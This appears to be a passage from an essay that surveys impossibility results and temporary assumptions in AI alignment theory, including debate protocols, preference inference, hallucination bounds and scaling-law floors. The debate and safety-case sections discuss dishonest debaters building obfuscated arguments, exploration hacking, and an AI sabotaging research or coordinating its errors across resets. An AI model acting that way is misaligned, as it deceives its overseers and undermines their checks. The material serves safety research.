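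A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. An agent that gave up the search early would have taken the 10, so more compute makes this design worse. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not take the 10, it has to divide by zero to calculate what would happen if it did.

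Some theorists have responded by weakening realizability. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, also drops the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The reasoner assigns a probability to each mathematical sentence, and the theory treats these probabilities as prices in a market where simple, fast programs place bets. The reasoner meets the standard if no such program can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount, so it does not need a true hypothesis. Garrabrant's group found an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees do not specify how long the long run is.

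Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe the whole world. Emmy might believe that an alarm sounds whenever a certain door opens and have no opinion about anything else. Her hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that agree with this rule, and she chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the set. To get a guarantee, she needs only a true partial description, which can be small enough to fit in her memory. But she has to assume the worst about everything the description leaves out, so a vague description guarantees very little.

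Emmy's inability to hold a complete, detailed model is therefore permanent, but the assumption that she needs one is not.

### Goals that behaviour cannot reveal

An AI system could try to learn what a person wants by watching what she does, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

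Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Her rewards | Her planner | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| tea 1, coffee 0 | picks the action with the highest reward | tea |
| tea −1, coffee 0 | picks the action with the lowest reward | tea |
| tea 0, coffee 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards are | tea |

A helpful machine will bring her tea if it accepts the explanation in the top row, and coffee if it accepts the one in the middle row. Watching her make more choices would not show which explanation is right, because reversing both the goals and the planner leaves every choice the same. Asking her would not help either, since answering a question is also behaviour, and a planner that works against her goals would make her give the wrong answer. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would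 produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not help to rule out absurd ones like the one in the middle row. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Explanations like the one in the bottom row can be simpler than a reasonable account of a real person, because they only reproduce her behaviour, while a reasonable account also has to divide it into goals and mistakes. They describe this part of their argument as only semi-formal. Program length depends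 on the programming language, and anyone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol.

An assumption about the planner breaks the tie. Many methods assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how reliably they follow their goals. If the woman takes tea on nine mornings out of ten, then

β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

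Her behaviour determines only the product of β and the difference in reward, which stays the same if both change sign. If the programmer assumes that β is positive, meaning that she is more likely to choose what she prefers, the programmer can infer that she prefers tea.

The assumption can still lead to wrong conclusions. A person who smokes every day and wishes he didn't would look like someone who wants to smoke, because the method assumes that mistakes are random and his are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*. They note that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Any particular normative assumption may be temporary, because researchers may find better ones, but they will always need at least one.

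### How much people would have to say

Even with the tie-breaking assumption, people who explain their goals to a machine must communicate some minimum amount. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs about the actual state, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the expected scores differ by at most ε with high probability.

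Nayebi makes the agents perfectly rational, gives them unlimited compute and assumes that every message arrives. Any difficulty that remains should then affect real agents too. Even so, there are cases in which every possible protocol needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this amount, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. More compute does not help, because the messages carry information that the receivers lack and could not work out themselves.

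The formula describes how the number of bits grows but leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, a hundred agents would need about 660,000 bits to agree about ten objectives to within 0.01, which is less data than an ordinary phone photograph. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective.

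Nayebi's bound for a narrower class of protocols is much more severe. In these protocols, each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and the agents begin by working their way to a common set of starting beliefs. In the worst case they need at least on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If states differ in 100 yes-or-no features, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A channel that carries a billion bits per second would need about 40 trillion years to transmit that many. Nayebi also gives an explicit procedure by which the agents always reach agreement, but the number of messages it may need grows in proportion to D as well. Agreement is therefore possible in principle, and unlimited compute does not make it affordable.

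Agents with limited compute do worse because they have to learn about rare states by sampling. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), includes an example in which such agents need more resources than there are atoms in the observable universe.

These results concern the hardest cases. Nayebi proves that some objectives and starting beliefs require this many bits, but does not prove that human ones do. People rarely treat 10³⁰ situations as unrelated, and a rule such as "never disable the alarm" covers a great many at once. The requirement that every pair of agents agree is also optional, because the people in charge may not care whether two AI systems agree with each other. A language model also receives an enormous number of bits about human preferences from training on human text. Those bits count towards the total, but they are easier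 to obtain than human supervisors' time.

Nayebi concludes from the bounds that developers should choose a few objectives and focus their checks on the states where an error would be dangerous, rather than try to cover all states evenly.

### When a language model must state falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often calibrated language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. The title's first word is easy to forget, but the limit applies only to calibrated models. For those models, it holds for any design, even if the training data contain no errors.

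Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It uses a method of estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample occur exactly once, then about a fifth of future draws will be facts that the sample did not contain at all. A model that imitates the statistics of its training text will therefore make new statements of this type about a fifth of the time. It cannot tell which of them are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible birthdays are false. Roughly, then,

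hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The proof does not explain why models invent references to scientific articles, because most article titles appear many times in the training data. It also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

The most important premise is calibration, which here means, roughly, that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala warned in their introduction that they had not shown hallucination to be inevitable, since developers can train a model further so that it makes fewer false statements but is less calibrated.

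Two years later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". This option does not remove the limit by itself, because the limit still holds for any model that remains calibrated.

The new proof turns the model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

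err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is the judge's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the judge will make many mistakes, and so will the model when it writes. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements that the judge accepts occur in the model's output and in the training text.

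A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. But if people in the training text usually answer the question, its δ is close to 1, so the formula no longer requires any errors. A more useful model would answer when it knows and decline when it doesn't. It would be miscalibrated in this technical sense because it declines more often than the people whose text it learned from, though most people would call it honest about its confidence.

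Developers usually begin with pretraining, which trains the model to predict a large body of text. This pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, the models that pretraining produces. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

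The popular conclusion that language models must always hallucinate assumed that the models are calibrated, and that conclusion has changed. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after further training to the way benchmarks are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

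### Checking what a program will do

A safety case would be much stronger if a program could read the code of any AI system and report whether the system would ever do harm. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such program can exist. His theorem shows that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine whether each program has it.

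Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever send a certain forbidden message. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q silently and then sends the message. The new program sends the message if and only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so no such checker can exist.

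*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that can carry out any computation, and concludes that no single procedure can decide, for every such system, whether it has a given alignment property. It also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some systems may be safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it. Neither result identifies a particular system that nobody can check.

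Both Rice and Turing also assume computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states, so a program that runs on it without outside input either stops within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A checker on a larger machine could in principle run the program for 2ⁿ steps and see whether it stops. Unlimited memory is therefore an idealization, much like the physicists' infinite number of particles. Dropping it makes the check possible, but for ordinary memory sizes the check would outlast the universe.

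Exhaustive waiting is the crudest method, but better ones also have limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on how much time and memory checking takes when it is possible at all. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means every known method takes exponentially long on some cases. For one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

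Rice's theorem still allows proofs that a particular program is safe, and programmers have produced them for small, critical pieces of software. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "not proved". For example, a checker could give that answer for every program that contains an instruction to use the network, and accept the rest. It would reject some harmless programs whose network instruction never runs, but every program it accepted would stay off the network. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* rightly notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and that safety is a matter of behaviour. But a property of the text can guarantee a property of the behaviour, as the absence of a network instruction does here.

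*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard. It argues that developers should therefore build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align an arbitrary one afterwards. This advice is hard to apply to language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and training isn't designed to make proofs about that behaviour easy.

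### Questions to put to an impossibility proof

The opening words of a proof often show whether it concerns the worst case or the typical case. Nayebi's theorems begin with "there exist", and NP-completeness results in effect do too, since they establish only that some cases are hard. Programmers have long used the simplex method to solve planning problems, even though Victor Klee and George Minty constructed cases in 1972 on which it takes exponentially long. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, by contrast, holds for every behaviour and every reward function, so there are no easy cases. The 2025 hallucination bound for arbitrary facts holds with at least 99 percent probability when the true answers are drawn at random, so it concerns typical cases within its model.

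A worst-case result matters more when someone is looking for the worst case. A criminal will search for a harmful program that the checker wrongly approves. A capable AI system with its own goals might do the same, so a worst-case proof that developers could ignore for a weak system may matter for a stronger one.

A bound may begin to apply only at a surprisingly large size. The hallucination bound for arbitrary facts subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a fifth of the examples are facts that appear once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 examples, the correction is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With a million examples, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent, and with a billion, about 19 percent. Pretraining datasets are large enough for the bound to matter, but a test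 on a small model with little data might show no sign of it.

Other versions weaken as the training data grow. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no useful limit once the data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala removed that dependence by adding an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over facts. Applying the stronger form to a real model therefore requires checking that assumption too.

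Designers can avoid a premise only if they control it and can accept the alternative. A developer can give up calibration by training a model to decline to answer, but a model that declines too often is useless. She can write a program that is easy to check, but customers or competitors may prefer a trained network if it does the job much better. No developer can make an agent larger than the world that contains it, or learn a person's goals from behaviour without assuming something about how that person makes decisions.

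## Removing the assumptions of a theory one at a time: AI safety via debate

Theorists can also learn which of a theory's assumptions are temporary by dropping them one at a time and proving what still holds. They have done this with debate, a proposed method for training AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue in front of a judge, who only has to decide which argued better. The original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Later versions removed that assumption, but each needed a new one.

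### The game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI debaters see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers train each debater to win as often as it can. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one of a great many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters choose their best statements, its outcome is evidence about all the others. The method depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

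For example, suppose a debate has two statements. Alice says A or B, and then Bob replies C or D. If the judge would side with Alice after every exchange except A followed by D, Alice should say B, because she then wins whatever Bob replies. In general, she can win if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with her. A debate of 40 statements with two options for each has 2⁴⁰ possible exchanges, about a trillion, but the judge still reads only one.

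A judge runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a judge can answer alone. NP contains those for which the judge can check a proposed proof of "yes", so it corresponds to a judge listening to a single debater. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than P and NP, because a machine with n bits of memory can work through 2ⁿ cases one after another.

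Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof uses a known result that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of the form "there is a statement such that for every reply there is a statement such that ...". The two debaters take turns choosing the statements and replies in this chain.

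For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks out that half. Alice divides it again, and after about 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some subtraction and one test, but Alice has to know the true totals. Finding the first total takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite, so the theorem is an unbounded solution. They called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to cover all of PSPACE.

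"AI safety via debate" lists five other simplifications under the heading "Removing oversimplifications", with a remedy for each. For example, if a question is too large to show the judge, the debaters can reveal parts of it. If human time is too expensive, developers can train a model to predict the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues tested the remedy for large questions by having debaters reveal single pixels of a handwritten digit. This raised the accuracy of a judge that saw only six pixels from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The assumption of unlimited compute was not on the list and has proved much harder to remove.

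### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous words, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what was said later. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theorem to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

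They could not stop what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater denies this by claiming that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. But someone who could tell which claim was false for every X could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

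Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by picking a related subclaim that would be true about half the time even if her answer were wrong, arguing for it, and then repeating this. She soon has either a true claim to defend or a collection of false premises from which almost anything follows. She doesn't need to know which premises are false, so her opponent can't learn from her which ones they are.

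This problem follows from limiting the debaters' compute. The 2018 theorem assumes Bob can point to the bad half of the argument at every division. With unlimited compute he can inspect every step, but with limited compute he may know by some shortcut that the conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. If one step is faulty and he picks a half at random at each of 20 divisions, he finds it in about one debate in a million. The judge can't take his word that an error exists, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a long argument that was sound.

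Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited compute, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from NEXP to MA, which contains questions with polynomial-length proofs that a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify. Bohr's result survived as an approximation when Sommerfeld dropped the assumption that the electron was slow, but any polynomial limit on the debaters, however large, removes most of debate's original guarantee.

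### Writing out the whole argument

Three years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules under which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a question in one step, and count how often the judge consults it. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, while the judge must ask real people.

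In the simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out all T steps of her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters' work is on the order of T log T, and the judge's is on the order of l log T, where l is the length of a question put to a person. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because Bob can check every step in about the time she took to write it.

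Brown-Cohen and colleagues' more general theorem allows for people who disagree, so that each judgement is "yes" with some probability. Small errors in thousands of these probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion, so they require that if no single probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The debaters then need time on the order of K²T log T, and the judge needs time on the order of K² + l log T and on the order of K² human judgements. The judge reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict brings that probability as close to 1 as needed.

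These requirements are acceptable only when K is small. In the worst case K is proportional to T, and the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 judgements on the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. Even when K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements. A practical system could presumably use far fewer, since the theorem only requires that the number not grow with the length of the argument.

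Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rules with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks raters about that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

The added restriction requires that people could check the whole argument themselves, given enough time. In the prime-counting debate, Alice never had to list the roughly 10⁶⁰ numbers below 2²⁰⁰. Under the new rules she would have to write out every step of her count, which she could not do. The theory also assumes that debaters predict human judgements very accurately, which might become true with better models. Some problems may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that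 consult human judgement.

### Replacing objections with probabilities

Debaters who must write everything out can no longer zoom in on one small part of a huge argument, which was the main attraction of the 2018 game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores this ability by giving the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim, and the process repeats for d rounds, until human judgement settles the last one. When Bob's probabilities in successive rounds are inconsistent and Alice has predicted the direction of his error, she gains points and he loses the same number.

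Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives every subclaim a probability of 90 percent while rejecting the argument as a whole. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90 percent is too low. If the judge could settle it at once, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, because Alice now has to find an error in his probabilities, which she can't do without knowing more than he does.

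But Bob could use the same tactic dishonestly. If a sound argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, he can claim that exactly one is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. Each probability is then off by only one percentage point, but his verdict on the whole argument is completely wrong. The theory excludes this with a condition called *ρ-stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so is stable with ρ = 4, since a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100.

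With these definitions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob's computation is a circuit with on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² elements, each of which may query Alice's strategy, where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small.

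The limit on a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. When the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects true answers along with false ones, so it becomes less useful but no less safe. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because stability was defined using conditional probabilities. Three of the later co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version defines stability using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

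How stable an argument needs to be depends partly on how much compute developers have. The conclusion can change only if at least one of the q subclaim answers in a round changes, and the probability of that is at most qε, so every argument is stable with ρ = q. But developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. With ten subclaims per round and ten rounds, ρ = 2 means about a thousand debates, ρ = 4 about a million, and ρ = 10 about ten billion. The full argument also has ten billion smallest steps, so in the worst case developers might as well check all of them. Faster computers would let developers use somewhat less stable arguments, but debate loses its advantage over checking every step as ρ approaches q.

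Stability therefore limits which questions this protocol can settle efficiently. Nobody has proved that every other protocol needs it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that a computer check fragile chains of reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, while debate handles conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. This would help with a drug trial, but neither method suits a plan that can fail at any one of a hundred uncertain steps.

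### What a safety case would still assume

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need much more than these theorems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out what such a safety case would have to show. In its example, an AI system does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the operators reset the data centre. To argue that the system will not sabotage the research, the developer has to show that training has taught it to play the debate game well, that good play means mostly correct answers, that its error rate will not rise in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

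The second of those grounds depends on the judge. A judge's random mistakes average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking judges' decisions against known answers in fields such as mathematics, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions with no answer key. Doubly-efficient debate also leaves open whether the method works if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

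Experiments show how far present judges are from the ideal one. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading a debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

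That supports debate over a single adviser, but judges who are still wrong more than 40 percent of the time would give a model a very noisy training signal. The experiment was also small, with 507 participants spread over five studies. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. The fall was not statistically significant.

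Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this condition as a hypothesis.

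They also found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from a single critique, whereas the theorems are about what debaters gain from many rounds of argument. But neither experiment trained its debaters to win, so neither tested the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

It is also unknown whether training would reach that equilibrium. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Buhl and colleagues also say they do not know how to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Alice was already playing as well as she could, her reward should not fall much. Training can also make judge errors worse.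 Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and others in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

Even successful training would leave some errors. If a system takes 2,000 actions before a reset and one in a thousand is bad, we should expect about two bad actions. That is tolerable if sabotage takes fifty bad actions, but not if it takes one. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system uses its errors as harmfully as possible, and the calculation fails if the system can coordinate its errors across resets. The argument also assumes that a few errors are harmless, which they expect to be false for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They judge the whole argument "not strong with current techniques".

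The table gives the present class of each assumption, including those that later versions introduced.

| Assumption | Version that removed it | What replaced it | Present class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest debater has unlimited compute | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A complete argument that people could check, written out in full | Temporary, now dropped |
| The judge always gives the same answer to the same question | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A limit, K, on how much small shifts in judgement can change the conclusion | Temporary, now dropped |
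| The debaters write out the complete argument | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer | Temporary, now dropped |
| A complete argument that people could check exists, even if nobody writes it out | None | Nothing yet | Unsettled, perhaps permanent for debaters with limited compute |
| The argument is stable | None | Machine-checked proofs for some fragile arguments, as a proposal | Unsettled, a limit of this protocol but not proved for others |
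| The judge makes few systematic errors | None | Better judging procedures, as a proposal | Temporary by intention |
| Training reaches the intended equilibrium | None | Tests for exploration hacking, as a proposal | Temporary by intention |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | None | Nothing yet | Lapsing |

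## Judging permanence from trends across model sizes

When no theorem settles whether a fault is permanent, researchers can measure it in models trained with different amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results and see whether the curve is falling toward zero. They don't need to know what causes the fault, but they have to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest model they tested.

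### Fitting a residual floor

The usual formula is

error = F + A × C^(−a),

where C is training compute and the researchers choose F, A and a to fit the data. The last term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, at a rate that depends on a. F is the residual floor, the part of the error that, according to the fitted curve, will remain however much compute developers add. If F is zero, the fault looks temporary. If F is above zero, compute alone will not remove the fault, although a better method might.

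Two invented curves show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart.

| Training compute C | No floor: 0.5 × C^(−0.2) | Floor of 0.1: 0.1 + 0.4 × C^(−0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.106 |

A team whose largest model used a hundred times as much compute as its smallest would get almost the same three numbers from either curve. The largest difference is 1.5 percentage points, at C = 10, which is about the standard error at that score on a test of 1,000 questions. The team therefore could not tell which curve its models were following. At C = 1,000,000, the fault has nearly disappeared on one curve but has levelled off at about one case in ten on the other.

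Suppose each of three models uses ten times the compute of the one before, and their errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃. The curve through all three points has the floor

F = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂).

With e₁ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.2, the estimated floor is 0.1 if the middle error is 0.300 and zero if it is 0.316. A difference of 1.6 points in one measurement can therefore determine whether the estimated floor is above zero. A wider range of models makes the two curves in the table easier to distinguish, since they are 2.5 points apart at C = 1,000 and 4.6 points apart at C = 10,000.

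Even if the floor is zero, the error may fall slowly as compute grows. With a = 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times as much compute, and cutting it to a hundredth takes ten billion times as much.

Published curves are open to the same doubt. In a preprint, *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) gathered 117 published curves relating models' errors to resources such as training compute, model size and response time. The median curve had 11 models. Ignatov then simulated curves of that typical design with a true floor of zero and fitted the usual formula to them. The fitted floor accounted for 1 to 98 percent of the error, depending on the curve's shape. For the published curves, the median share was 96 percent, which a curve with no floor can also produce. Ignatov compares the problem to estimating what share of patients a treatment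 has cured. A trial that stops after five years cannot distinguish cured patients from those who will relapse in the sixth.

A fitted floor of zero needs similar caution. Safety probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports floors for probes on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on up to a million labelled examples. The fitted floor was zero on five of six tasks and 0.002 on the other, which is good evidence that probe errors keep falling across this range. But in two settings the fitted curves typically missed the measured errors by 0.03 to 0.04, so a real floor of a percentage point or two could be hard to detect. One of the fitted exponents also ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across five families of models, so a trend in one family is a poor guide to another.

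Flaws in a test can cause some of the error that seems to remain at any model size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines image classifiers under attacks that change every pixel slightly. Its fitted curves implied that some error would remain even with unlimited compute. The best model classified 73.71 percent of the attacked images correctly and got 2,629 wrong. When people looked at the misclassified images, their answers suggested that 727 were invalid, because the attack had made the picture ambiguous or made it look like something else. These invalid images account for about seven percentage points of the error. Testers can remove that part of the error by discarding the images, without using more compute.

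It also matters whether a model makes the same mistakes every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Suppose a model gets a tenth of yes-or-no questions wrong. Taking the majority of five answers cuts the error to below 1 percent if the model errs at random on each attempt, but doesn't help if it always fails on the same tenth. Two models can therefore have the same residual floor in training compute even though more inference compute would lower the error of only one of them. In the paper's synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew.

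### Trends that changed direction

The formula can describe only a fault that shrinks steadily or levels off, but some faults get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. In several cases, it would have been wrong to conclude from such a trend that the fault was permanent, or at least that more compute would not fix it, though that conclusion might have been reasonable.

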